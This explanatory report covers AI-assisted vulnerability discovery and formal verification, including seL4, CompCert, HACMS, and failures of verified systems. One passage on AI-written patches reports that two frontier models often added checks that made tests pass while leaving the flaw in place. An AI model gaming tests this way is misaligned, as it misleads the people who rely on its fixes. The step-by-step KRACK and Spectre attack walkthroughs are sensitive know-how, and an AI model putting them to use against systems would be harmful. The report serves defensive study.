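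Stronger models also continued to find flaws in other widely used software. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026), published in late October, describes five attacks that an unreleased model had developed over the previous few months. One took control of the Chrome browser after a single click, and another did so on Linux with no action by the user. The others were against Safari, Android's lock screen and Windows. Google, Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation were among the organisations that received Mythos Preview in April for defensive work, according to The Next Web. Their searches had either missed these flaws or not yet reached them.

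### Estimating how many are left

Two searches of the same code can give an estimate of how many flaws both missed. Ecologists count fish the same way. They catch some, mark and release them, and then check how many fish in a second catch are marked.

Suppose two teams search a program for flaws independently. The first finds 60, the second finds 50, and 30 flaws are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's 60 flaws. If it also found about half of the flaws the first team missed, its 50 are about half of the total, so the program has about 100. Together the teams found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different flaws, so about 20 are still undiscovered.

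The calculation assumes that a flaw found in one search is no more likely than any other to be found in the second. In practice, some flaws are easy for everyone to find and others are hard for everyone. Suppose both teams used fuzzers that detect only crashes, and the program also contains 100 flaws that never cause one. The teams' lists would not change, and the estimate would still be 20, but the true number left would be 120. When both teams tend to miss the same flaws, their lists overlap more than they would if the searches were independent, so the estimate is too low.

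The security company Echo had three AI models search three widely used open-source projects, once each, according to *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped* (Smith, 2026). The models produced 121 distinct findings. Of these, 100 were each reported by only one model, 20 by two, and one by all three.

Assume for simplicity that each model had the same chance of finding each flaw, independently of the others. A chance of one in six and a total of 288 flaws fit the results almost perfectly:

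| Models that find the flaw | Share of all flaws | Expected out of 288 | Echo's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one | 3 × 1/6 × (5/6)² = 34.7% | 100 | 100 |
| Exactly two | 3 × (1/6)² × 5/6 = 6.9% | 20 | 20 |
| All three | (1/6)³ = 0.5% | 1.3 | 1 |
| None | (5/6)³ = 57.9% | 167 | unknown |

On these assumptions, the three models together missed more than half of the flaws. The estimate could be too low because the models share blind spots, but it could also be too high because some findings were wrong and the models searched for different things. The models rated 55 of the 121 findings as high or critical, and when Echo tried to exploit those, 13 did not work at all. False findings mostly appear on only one list, so they make the lists look more different than they are. Searching for different things also reduces the overlap. In one case, according to Echo, GLM-5.3 never opened the faulty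 part of the code, GPT-5.6 Sol read it while looking for another kind of attack, and only Claude Mythos 5.1 noticed the flaw.

The figure of 167 is therefore rough, but the small overlap still matters. Echo researcher Yuval Saggie concludes that another model will very likely find flaws that the first one missed. A defender who searches with one model until it finds nothing more may leave flaws that an attacker could find with a different model.

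### Flaws that cause no crash

Fuzzers need a signal that something has gone wrong, usually a crash or a forbidden memory access. A logic bug, in which software violates a rule that its programmers usually left unwritten, may produce neither. For example, a program can give one user access to another's files while running normally. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with these bugs.

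The researchers collected 21 logic bugs that programmers had already fixed in four open-source projects, including the database SQLite. They gave Mythos 5 the old source code without the fix. To score, the model had to supply an input for which the old and the corrected program gave different results. It had three runs at each bug and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. In half of the trials the researchers also told it which rule the code broke. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, gives the results:

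| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and testing the code as an agent | 11 | 20 |
| Arguing informally that the code is correct | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution (running code on symbols instead of particular values) | 0 | 13 |
| Fuzzing with the model's help | 0 | 1 |

The count of 13 bugs for symbolic execution overstates how well that technique works, because the model found them while reading the code and the symbolic engine confirmed only two. Fuzzing found almost nothing, even when the model knew the rule. Years of fuzzing are therefore very weak evidence of how many logic bugs a program has.

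Knowing the rule nearly doubled the success of code reading and more than doubled that of informal argument. Much of the difficulty is therefore in working out what the program should do, which is again the problem of missing specifications. Newer models are better at this. Without being told the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. The test is small, and *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* (Antipov, 2026) notes that the newer models memorized some of the old bugs in training. Even so, Mythos 5.2 missed six, so a clean report from it would be weak evidence that a program has no logic bugs.

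The models found 316 other bugs in the old versions of the test projects. Programmers already knew about or had fixed 189 of them, and Anthropic is reporting the other 127. In separate tests, the researchers looked for unknown flaws in other software. They found one in Apple's macOS that let any user change who owned system files, and so take full control of the computer. Hardware protection against memory errors would not have stopped this, because no memory error occurs.

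The separate round also exposed more than a hundred faults in the eBPF verifier, the part of Linux that checks that small programs supplied by users are safe before the kernel runs them. In a flaw dating from 2020, the verifier correctly assumed that a valid memory address is never zero, but applied this to a comparison of only 32 bits. A 64-bit address can be nonzero even when 32 of its bits are all zero. The verifier therefore approved programs that made dangerous memory reads, and a local user could exploit this to gain higher privileges. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that writing formal proofs also exposes long-hidden bugs.

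### Old code and new code

Besides finding existing flaws, programmers can add fewer new ones. The best-known evidence that this works is Google's experience with its phone operating system, Android. Google began writing more of Android's new code in memory-safe languages such as Rust, while leaving most of the old C and C++ code in place. Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (Jeff Vander Stoep and Alex Rebert, 2024) reports that memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, and from 223 a year to fewer than 50.

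Vander Stoep and Rebert think this worked without rewriting the old code because flaws are concentrated in new code, while those in old code have gradually been found and fixed. Using data on how long vulnerabilities survive, they calculate that new code has 3.4 to 7.4 times as many vulnerabilities per line as five-year-old code. That corresponds to removing 22% to 33% of the remaining flaws each year.

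Vander Stoep's *Rust in Android* (2025) reports that Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, and had fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, against roughly 1,000 per million for Android's C and C++. The comparison somewhat favours Rust, since people have had less time to search the newer code, but that could hardly explain a rate several thousand times lower.

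The gain is limited to one family of flaws. *No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) distinguishes rules that every program should follow, such as memory safety, from rules specific to one program, such as "every voter can only vote once". A language can enforce the first kind for all programs, but not the second kind, which differ from program to program. The protection also depends on a correct compiler. According to Antipov, Anthropic's logic-bug study found several dozen faults in Rust's compiler, including one that let a program use memory it had already freed, which the language is meant to prevent.

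A simple model shows how adding and removing flaws work together. Suppose a program starts the year with *S* flaws. During the year defenders remove a fixed share *r* of them, and programmers add 100 new ones while changing the code. The number at the start of the next year is

(1 − *r*) × *S* + 100.

The number stops changing when removals equal additions, so that *r* × *S* = 100 and *S* = 100/*r*.

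| Share removed each year | Flaws in the long run | Fixes a year in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 500 | 100 |
| 50% | 200 | 100 |
| 90% | 111 | 100 |

Better searching lowers the number of flaws, but never to zero while the code keeps changing. Even if defenders found every flaw in a yearly search, programmers would add 100 more before the next one. In the long run, the number of fixes a year is the same in every row, because it depends only on how many flaws programmers add. We therefore can't tell from a steady number of fixes how many flaws are left.

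In the same model, a better tool causes a temporary rise in fixes. Suppose defenders have been removing 20% of flaws a year, the program has settled at 500 flaws, and a new tool raises the share to 50%. They fix 250 flaws in the first year, 175 in the second and about 138 in the third, and the yearly number of fixes gradually returns to 100. Firefox's fixes have also peaked suddenly and then declined, but they have not returned to the level of 2025. Mozilla may still be working through old flaws with steadily better AI models, or programmers may have been adding flaws before 2026 faster than anyone was removing them.

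Adding fewer new flaws greatly reduces the number that remain. If programmers add 10 a year instead of 100, and defenders remove half of the existing flaws each year, the program settles at 20 flaws. If programmers stop changing the code, only about one of 1,000 flaws remains after ten years. At the same removal rate, a small component that gains one flaw every ten years has an average of 0.2, so it has none most of the time. Reading (b) is therefore most plausible for large programs that change quickly, and much less plausible for small, stable ones. Mozilla plans to scan each change to Firefox as programmers submit it, which would catch some new flaws before they reach users.

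Repairs can also add flaws. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six complicated real vulnerabilities. The models seldom closed every known route of attack without changing how the program behaved. They often fixed only some of the faulty paths, or added a check that made the tests pass but left the cause in place. Six difficult cases are weak evidence about routine repairs, and both models are now several months old. But a company that lets AI write its patches without expert review could remove a larger share of its software's flaws while also adding more new ones.

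The model's least realistic assumption is that defenders remove a fixed share of flaws. Schneier expects AI tools to clear up the obvious flaws first, leaving subtle ones that take more work to find. The share would then fall over time unless the tools keep improving. People also have to keep up with the flaws the tools find. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's repairs, and ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (2026) describes Microsoft as struggling to fix its flaws as fast as AI found them.

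### Between the fix and the installation

All these counts refer to the newest version of a program, but many computers run older ones. Once a project publishes a fix, attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw and attack anyone who has not updated. Rescorla worried about these attacks in 2005.

The PHP2Shell flaws showed how urgent this can become. They affected PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026, PHP's developers released emergency fixes for the two critical flaws, which security researchers had found with help from OpenAI and Google models, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word had leaked before the fixes were ready. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily restricted access to their sites because they feared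 that attackers using AI would exploit the flaws before they were fixed.

By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). Two days later Security NEXT reported a warning from US authorities that attackers were exploiting the flaw. It also reported that PAN-OS, the operating system of Palo Alto Networks' firewalls, was affected and that its fixes were coming out in stages. A site owner who had updated PHP promptly could therefore still have been waiting for a fix for the site's firewall.

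Large organisations often delay updates to test them first, because an update can break other software. Schneier thinks AI could shorten this delay by testing patches on a copy of the organisation's systems. He is less hopeful about the many internet-connected devices, such as cameras and factory controllers, that have no security team behind them. Some of these cannot accept updates, so any flaw in them will last as long as the device stays in use.

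## What does a proof about a program guarantee?

Even a very good search for flaws covers only what the searchers try. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification for every input the proof covers. This guarantee holds as long as the proof's assumptions are true.

Tests can miss bugs even in a single line of C, as Klein, Andronick and colleagues show in *seL4*:

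```c
if (x < y) z = x/y; else z = y/x;
```

Testing this program with x = 4, y = 2 and with x = 8, y = 16 runs every part without an error. But it divides by zero when x = −1 and y = 0, and also when x = 0 and y = −1. Proving that it never divides by zero would require showing, among other things, that y is never zero when x is smaller than y. That is false, so the attempt would fail and expose the bug.

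### Proving the sixteen-byte routine

The corrected message-copying routine is short enough to prove by hand. Here it is with the copying written as a loop that moves one byte at a time:

```c
void receive(const char *message, size_t declared) {
    char space[16];
    if (declared > sizeof space) return;
    size_t i = 0;
    while (i < declared) {
        space[i] = message[i];
        i = i + 1;
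    }
    /* ... use the message ... */
}
```

The copying routine's specification has a precondition, which must be true when the routine starts, and a postcondition, which the proof shows is true when the routine ends.

- **Precondition:** `message` points to at least `declared` bytes that the routine may read.
- **Postcondition:** The routine has written only to `space` and its counter `i`. If `declared` is at most 16, the first `declared` bytes of `space` match the message.

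If `declared` is more than 16, the routine returns before it copies anything, so the postcondition holds. Otherwise the loop runs, and the number of rounds depends on the message. The proof covers every possible number of rounds at once by using a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the first round and after each one. The invariant is that *i* ≤ `declared` ≤ 16, that the first *i* bytes of `space` match the message, and that the routine has written nowhere else.

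1. **Before the first round**, *i* is 0 and the routine has copied nothing. The length check guarantees that `declared` ≤ 16, so the invariant holds.
2. **In each round**, suppose the invariant holds at the start. The round runs only if *i* < `declared`, so *i* is at most 15 and `space[i]` is inside the 16 bytes. By the precondition, the routine may read `message[i]`. After the copy, the first *i* + 1 bytes match. Then *i* goes up by one and is still at most `declared`, so the invariant holds again.
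3. **When the loop stops**, *i* is no longer less than `declared`. The invariant says that it isn't greater either, so the two are equal and the first `declared` bytes match.
4. **The loop does stop**, because `declared` − *i* is a whole number that falls by one in each round and cannot go below zero.

Step 2 applies to any round, so the invariant holds after one round, and therefore after two, and so on. These few lines cover all 2¹²⁸ possible 16-byte messages and every shorter one.

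A programming mistake makes one of the steps fail. If the programmer had written `declared > 17` in the length check, the first step would show only that `declared` ≤ 17. The counter could then reach 16, and the second step would fail because `space[16]` is outside the 16 bytes.

If a caller passes on a declared length greater than the number of bytes that arrived, it violates the precondition. The proof then guarantees nothing, and the leak described earlier occurs. Verifying the whole program therefore also requires proving that every caller meets the precondition.

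Proofs about real programs have too many steps for people to check reliably, so programmers rely on a proof assistant. The developers of seL4 used one called Isabelle/HOL. People devise and guide the proof, and Isabelle accepts a step only if it follows from the rules of logic.

### seL4, layer by layer

The kernel of an operating system has full control of the hardware, so a flaw in it can undo every other protection. seL4 is a microkernel, meaning it contains only the code that needs this control. Drivers, file systems and networking run outside it as ordinary programs. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) describe the kernel at three levels of detail. The table illustrates each level using the scheduler, which chooses the thread (a running task) that gets the processor next.

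| Layer | How it describes the scheduler | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification: what the kernel does | Pick any thread that is ready, or the idle thread | 4,900 lines of Isabelle |
| Executable specification: how it does it | Go through the queues from highest to lowest priority and take the first ready thread | 13,000 lines of Isabelle |
| C code: the actual program | The same search, with pointers, arrays and packed bits | 8,700 lines of C |

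The team proved that each layer refines the one above, meaning that the upper layer allows everything the lower layer can do. Suppose threads A, B and C are ready and B has the highest priority. The executable specification picks B. The abstract specification allows A, B, C or the idle thread, so it permits this choice. If the code could pick a thread still waiting for a message, the proof would fail.

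To cover every possible run, the team defined a relation between the states of the two layers. They then proved that if two states are related and the lower layer takes a step, the upper layer can take a step after which the new states are also related. The relation plays the same role as the loop invariant in the small routine. The C code refines the executable specification, which refines the abstract one, so the C code does only what the abstract specification allows.

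The theorem makes no assumption about the attacker's skill. Klein and colleagues model a program running on the kernel as able to change any memory it has access to, in any way. The proof therefore covers hostile programs as well as harmless and faulty ones.

Most of the work went into invariants, of which the team proved more than 150. Every kernel operation has to preserve all of them, including operations that seem unrelated. One group of invariants rules out use-after-free, a common flaw in which a program keeps using a reference to memory that now holds something else. Before seL4 reuses a region of memory, it must be sure that nothing still refers to the old contents, but searching the whole memory would be slow. It checks only whether the region's capability, a token that carries the right to use it, has any descendants in a tree of capabilities. The invariants show why this is enough:

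- Every object in use has a capability somewhere in memory.
- Any capability to an object inside the region descends from the region's own capability, so a region without descendants contains no object in use.
- Whenever one object refers to another, the kernel can trace the reference back from the second object, so no forgotten reference can remain.

A proof about C code still depends on the compiler to translate the code correctly into the binary the processor runs. For some processors, a separate set of automatic tools proves that the compiled kernel behaves as the C code should, so the team doesn't have to trust the compiler.

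### What the theorems exclude

According to Klein and colleagues, the proof rules out these flaws in the kernel, as long as its assumptions hold:

- writing or reading outside an array, and running code that an attacker has injected
- using an empty pointer or one that points to the wrong type of object
- leaking memory, or freeing memory that is still in use
- dividing by zero, integer overflow and similar errors
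- getting stuck in an endless loop during a system call (a request from a program to the kernel)
- acting on a program's request without checking its arguments

They add that this does not make seL4 "secure for any purpose". A kernel could follow its specification perfectly and still let one program read another's memory, if the specification allowed it. The researchers therefore proved further theorems about the specification. *The seL4 verification project*, a page from Trustworthy Systems, the group that created the kernel, lists a 2011 paper on integrity and a 2013 paper on confidentiality. Integrity means a program cannot change data without permission, and confidentiality means it cannot learn information without permission.

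Refinement automatically extends many properties of the specification to the code, but not necessarily confidentiality. A scheduler that ran thread A when a secret bit was 0 and thread B when it was 1 would still obey the rule "pick any ready thread", but anyone who could see which thread ran would learn the secret. For years the confidentiality proof therefore required a timetable built into the kernel that gave each isolated group of programs a fixed amount of time. In June 2026 Proofcraft (2026), a company that extends seL4's proofs, announced a verified version that can switch between several prepared timetables, such as one for startup and one for normal operation.

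The security theorems also require the system's developers to set it up correctly. If they give two programs write access to each other's memory, the integrity theorem doesn't protect either from the other. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* describes a verified start-up program, available for some versions, that gives each program exactly the access rights the developers have specified.

### What the proofs assume

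The trusted base of a proof is everything that must be right for its guarantee to hold. For seL4, it includes the specification. The seL4 Foundation warns that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". Klein and colleagues concede that a "cynic" might say the proof shows only that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They reply that people can examine the abstract specification more easily than the C code, because its concepts are simpler and it is a third of the size when both are written in Isabelle. The specification can still be wrong, even though it is easier to examine.

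The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the project's other assumptions. The table adds the compiler, because the original 2009 proof also relied on the compiler being correct.

| Assumption | Why it matters | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| The compiler and linker are correct | The binary code might differ from the C code | The binary proof removes this assumption on some processors |
| The assembly code is correct | About 340 lines on Arm, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel, have no proof | Other groups have verified similar code |
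| The hardware works as modelled | It could be faulty, or someone could tamper with it | No proof about software can remove this |
| The kernel manages caches and address translation correctly | Mistakes could change what the kernel reads or writes | Researchers are working on a model of address translation |
| The boot code is correct | About 1,200 lines prepare the kernel's first state | The team verified the design of an earlier version |
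| The kernel's own memory behaves normally | People listed the necessary conditions, and the proof assistant cannot tell whether the list is complete | The team has shown that a fuller proof is possible |
| Devices that access memory directly behave properly | Such a device could overwrite the kernel | Developers can verify the drivers of these devices |
| The model includes every channel through which information can leak (confidentiality only) | The project knows that this is false, because the model leaves out timing | Researchers are working on timing protection |
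| The logic is consistent and Isabelle checks the proof correctly | A mistake could let a false theorem through | A small separate program can check the proof again |

The last assumption is the least worrying. Only a very small part of Isabelle's code has to be trusted, and an inconsistency in its logic would be a problem for much of mathematics. The seL4 Foundation considers the other assumptions much more likely to cause trouble. One of these, that cache management is correct, turned out to be false. In July 2026 the project fixed a critical cache-management error that let some programs crash even verified versions of seL4, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026).

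Reviewers can use the proof's assumptions to decide where to look. According to Klein and colleagues, the proof takes 7,500 lines of C "out of the equation". Reviewers and attackers can therefore both concentrate on the specification and the unproved parts.

### Which versions have which proofs

A proof applies to one version of the kernel, for particular hardware and settings. The table gives the best-covered version for each family of processors. It combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, as of May 2026, with Proofcraft's later announcements.

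| Processors | C code follows the specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Binary code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes, since August 2026 | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Announced in 2021, but not on the 2026 list |
| 64-bit x86 (most PCs and servers) | Yes | No | No |

Proof coverage varies even within a family. The 32-bit Arm versions that support virtual machines have no proofs of integrity or confidentiality. In June 2026 Proofcraft completed the first correctness proof for the version that shares processor time between critical and less critical tasks, but the proof covers only RISC-V.

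All the proofs cover only a single processor core, while most modern computers have several. Proofcraft is extending them to a design that runs a separate copy of the kernel on each core, and the seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules that project to finish in the third quarter of 2028. A product that "runs seL4" may therefore have only some of these guarantees.

### What the proof cost, and what it found

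The original proof of seL4 took about 20 person-years, with 9 spent on tools and libraries that other projects can reuse and 11 on proof work specific to seL4. Designing and writing the kernel took only 2.2 person-years. The proof was 200,000 lines long, or about 23 lines for each line of C. According to *seL4* (Heiser, 2026), the proofs now total well over a million lines.

Klein and colleagues expected that building and proving a similar kernel would take 8 person-years, because the tools now existed. They compared their costs with those of high-level security certification, which provides less assurance than a proof and, by a rule of thumb, cost $10,000 per line of code, or $87 million for seL4.

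Changing a verified program takes more work than changing an ordinary one. The team added a simple system call in a day and updated the proof in less than a week. Another new feature changed less than 5% of the code but broke many invariants, and repairing the proof took about a person-year, or 17% of the original effort.

Proving that the executable specification refines the abstract one led to about 500 changes in the two documents, about half of them due to mistakes in the algorithms or design. Student projects and porting the kernel to another processor had already revealed 16 defects in the C code, and the proof then revealed another 144. Many were typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but some could have crashed the kernel or made it vulnerable. For example, Arm's interrupt controller returns 255 when no interrupt is waiting, but one part of the code checked for zero. The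 kernel was new and few people had used it, so these figures don't show how the proof would compare with years of fuzzing.

The seL4 Foundation reports that nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since the proof was finished in 2009, despite constant testing and more than a decade of use. During the same period, people found defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel. One let an attacker who controlled a virtual machine and its managing program run code inside the kernel on some x86 processors. The project fixed it in July 2026. Another could crash the kernel on similar versions and was present from version 4 to version 13, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025).

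This comparison is useful because the verified and unverified parts belong to the same project and have similar standards. But the unverified parts include features such as virtualisation that may be harder to get right, so it isn't a controlled experiment. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reports that a later release fixed further problems after an audit of code outside the proofs, and that Anthropic had found a number of them. The audit concentrated on unproved code, so its results provide little evidence about the verified part.

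seL4 refutes the idea that every kernel has memory errors an attacker can use, at least under the stated assumptions. It does not refute reading (b), that every large program in use has an exploitable vulnerability, because it is small. Heiser puts mainstream operating systems at tens of millions of lines and says that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. If the specification grows in proportion to the code, a system 1,000 times as large as seL4 would take a million times the effort, or 11 million person-years. Dividing it into 1,000 independent parts of equal size would reduce this to 11,000. Heiser calls such a saving highly optimistic, because the parts would need extra specifications of how they interact. These figures assume that people write the proofs, whereas Anthropic reports that Claude has proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

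### A verified compiler under random testing

CompCert is a C compiler that translates programs into provably equivalent assembly language, as Fisher explains in *Using Formal Methods to Eliminate Exploitable Bugs*. CompCert's theorem covers every program the compiler accepts, whereas the seL4 tools check one compiled kernel at a time.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested compilers with Csmith, a tool they built to generate random C programs. They compiled each program with different compilers and compared the results of running it. If the results differed, at least one compiler had made a mistake. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

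CompCert also had early errors, but they were in parts that its proof did not cover. The optimising stages, which it did cover, had none of the bugs that Csmith found in those stages of every other compiler. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no mistranslation, after about six processor-years of testing, according to a passage quoted in *A clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019).

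The same tool had found such bugs in every other compiler it tested, so its failure to find any in CompCert is good evidence that the proof made a difference. But a determined attacker might find bugs that random programs miss, and the test could not show that the definition of C used in the proof is correct.

A verified compiler also doesn't fix bugs in the programs it compiles. The C standard doesn't define what happens when a program writes past the end of an array, so CompCert's theorem doesn't cover such a program. The original 16-byte routine, without its length check, would be just as exploitable after CompCert compiled it.

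### Attacking a helicopter

Between 2012 and 2017 the US defence research agency DARPA ran the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme to find out whether verified software could protect real vehicles. DARPA's *High Assurance Cyber Military Systems* defines high assurance as being functionally correct and meeting suitable safety and security requirements. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) argue in *The HACMS program* that protecting vehicles this way had become realistic because people could now verify software complex enough to be useful, such as seL4.

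The researchers worked on a small quadcopter and then on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Fisher's *Formal Methods at Scale* describes a design with two computers. One controlled the flight, using C code generated by special-purpose languages, which also generated statements to be proved about that code. The other communicated with the ground station and directed the flight computer. It ran seL4 with two separate partitions, one for all the security-critical code and one for the camera software, which ran on ordinary Linux.

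DARPA then had a red team, a group of experts who attack a system with its owner's permission, try to take control. The team could install its own code in the camera partition, so it did not have to break in from outside. Brookings' *Formal methods as a path toward better cybersecurity* reports that the team's repeated attempts to take control of the flight system all failed, although experienced hackers with this kind of direct access to software almost always find a way in.

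The designers had not verified Linux or the camera software, and the test assumed that an attacker already controlled both. The critical code was safe as long as seL4 kept the partitions apart and the critical code correctly handled every message from outside. The HACMS researchers had also proved properties of the whole system, including memory safety and protection against malformed messages. A designer can therefore protect a large system with a much smaller amount of verified code, provided all the dangerous functions are on the protected side.

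The red team's failure is weaker evidence than a proof for anything the theorems cover, because another team with more time might have tried something else. It is more useful as a test of what the theorems leave out, such as the unproved code, the hardware and how the designers connected the parts. Heiser describes a later test at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2021, where DARPA invited participants to "steal this drone" and nobody compromised its seL4-based system. Both tests were limited in time, and neither included everything a well-funded attacker could do to a vehicle, such as tampering with its chips before delivery.

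## How have formally verified systems failed?

The red team could not take over DARPA's verified helicopter, but other attacks on systems with security proofs have worked. Researchers have found failures caused by specifications that omitted something important, and by faults in unproved code, in hardware, and in the tools that compile the program and check the proof.

### A proved handshake and a reused key

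In 2017 most Wi-Fi networks used a security standard called WPA2. When a phone joins such a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point (the network's base station) to agree on a new encryption key. In 2005 Changhua He and colleagues had proved that this exchange keeps the key secret and assures each side of the other's identity. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published KRACK, the key reinstallation attack, which let an attacker within radio range decrypt traffic from many devices.

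WPA2 encrypts data with a keystream, a series of random-looking bits that the device computes from the key and a packet number. The packet number rises with every packet, so the keystream should never repeat. KRACK makes it repeat:

1. The phone receives the third handshake message, replies with the fourth, installs the key and starts numbering its packets.
2. The attacker blocks the fourth message. The phone is already sending encrypted data.
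3. The access point has received no reply, so it sends the third message again.
4. The phone installs the same key a second time and restarts the numbering. Its next packets reuse the earlier keystream.

Encryption flips each bit of the data wherever the keystream has a 1. Suppose the phone sends the letter H before the restart and the letter p after it:

| | Before the restart | After the restart |
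|---|---|---|
| Letter | H = 01001000 | p = 01110000 |
| Keystream | 10110011 | 10110011 |
| Transmitted | 11111011 | 11000011 |

Many packets have predictable contents, so the attacker may be able to guess the contents of the first transmission. Comparing them with the encrypted version gives the keystream, which the attacker can use to decrypt the second transmission.

The attacker never learns the key that the two sides agreed on and never impersonates either side, so both properties proved in 2005 are still true. As Vanhoef and Piessens pointed out, the proof did not model the installation of the key. It included no requirement that a device never use the same key with the same packet number twice. The problem was worse on some Linux and Android devices, whose software erased the key from memory after installing it, so the second installation used a key of all zeros.

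Manufacturers could fix the flaw with a software update that made devices install each key only once. In 2020 Cas Cremers, Benjamin Kiesl and Niklas Medinger published a model that includes key installation and packet numbers, and proved that the repaired protocol resists these attacks. They knew which property to add because KRACK had already shown that it was missing.

A specification error can also survive because nobody carried out the proof that would have exposed it. Symbolic Software (2026), a cryptography consultancy in dispute with the developers of the libcrux library, reports an error in the library's specification of a decompression function for ML-KEM, a key-agreement method meant to resist quantum computers. Trying to prove that the code matched the specification would have revealed the mismatch, but the project had configured the proof tool to accept the match without a proof.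 According to Symbolic Software, the project's status page still listed the component as verified.

### The code around the proof

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps data on several computers so that the service can continue when one fails. By reading and testing the code, they found 16 bugs:

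| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Unproved code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 |
| Specifications | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |
| Verified protocols (the rules by which the computers agree) | 0 |

One of the 11 bugs was in how Verdi saved its data. The server could damage its old saved copy before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between could lose both. This can break the protocol's main guarantee, that a confirmed change is permanent. Suppose that servers A, B and C store a value, and that the system confirms a change to the user once two of them have saved it. A and B save x = 5, and the system confirms it. Any later majority must include A or B, so the value should survive the loss of any one server. But if B crashes during a later save and restarts empty, and A then loses its connection, B and C form a majority in which neither server has x =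 5. The protocol's proof is still correct, but it assumes that servers don't lose data they have saved.

IronFleet's specification did not require each request to take effect exactly once, so a system that made a payment twice when the order was repeated could have satisfied it. One of the bugs in the verification tools was more alarming because it could make the tool report a program as verified when the underlying prover had crashed.

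The absence of protocol bugs is significant, because tests seldom produce the rare combinations of delays and crashes that often trigger them. Three research prototypes are too few to show how often verified systems fail, but most of the bugs were at the boundary between proved and unproved code, a small part of the system that testers can concentrate on.

Newer projects to verify zero-knowledge virtual machines have similar gaps. These machines run a program and produce a short cryptographic certificate that it ran correctly, which some blockchains use to avoid repeating the computation. *SoK* (Kolozyan, Sorger and colleagues, 2026) reviews these verification projects. Most prove that the equations describing the computation reject false results, but they leave other important components unverified. They also assume the correctness of the software that translates the real equations into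 the form used in the proof. If that translation were wrong, the proof would apply to a different machine from the one people use.

### Correct programs on real processors

Even if every line of a program has a proof, the processor can leak its data. Paul Kocher and colleagues demonstrated this with Spectre, an attack announced in January 2018. Consider a routine that checks an index before using it:

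```c
if (i < size) y = table[space[i] * 512];
```

A proof could establish that this line never reads outside `space`. But the processor may have to wait for `size` to arrive from main memory, which is slow. Instead of waiting, it predicts the result of the check from earlier runs, continues on that basis, and discards the results if the prediction was wrong. An attacker can exploit this:

1. The attacker calls the routine many times with valid values of `i`, so the processor comes to predict that the check will succeed.
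2. The attacker sends `i` = 1000, where the program keeps a secret byte with the value 83.
3. The processor predicts success, reads the 83 and fetches `table[83 * 512]` into its cache, a small, fast memory.
4. The processor discovers that 1000 is too large and discards `y`, but the table entry stays in the cache.
5. The attacker measures how long it takes to read each of the 256 possible entries. Number 83 is the fastest, which reveals the byte.

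In the usual mathematical model of a program, code guarded by a failed check never runs, and there is no cache. The theorem is true in that model because `y` never receives the secret, but the model omits the channel the attacker uses. Programmers can protect individual lines, but they have to find every line that needs it. If `space` has 16 bytes, replacing `i` with its last four binary digits keeps the index between 0 and 15 even when the prediction is wrong. An index of 1000, for example, becomes 8.

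Rowhammer lets an attacker change data in memory. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells form rows. Reading one row repeatedly can drain charge from neighbouring rows before the chip refreshes them, which flips some of their bits. Yoongu Kim and colleagues found the effect in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested in 2014. The following year, Mark Seaborn and Thomas Dullien used it to take control of Linux by flipping bits in page tables, the records of which memory each program may use. A flipped bit could give the attacker's program write access to a page table, and the program could then give itself access to the rest of memory.

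Rowhammer changes memory that the attacker's program has no access to, which violates seL4's assumption that the hardware works as modelled. Manufacturers have added error correction and extra refreshes, but researchers from ETH Zurich and Google still flipped bits in recent DDR5 memory in 2025. Dullien's array program showed that careful design can make a single flipped bit almost useless to an attacker. Designing a whole kernel to withstand many flips would be far harder.

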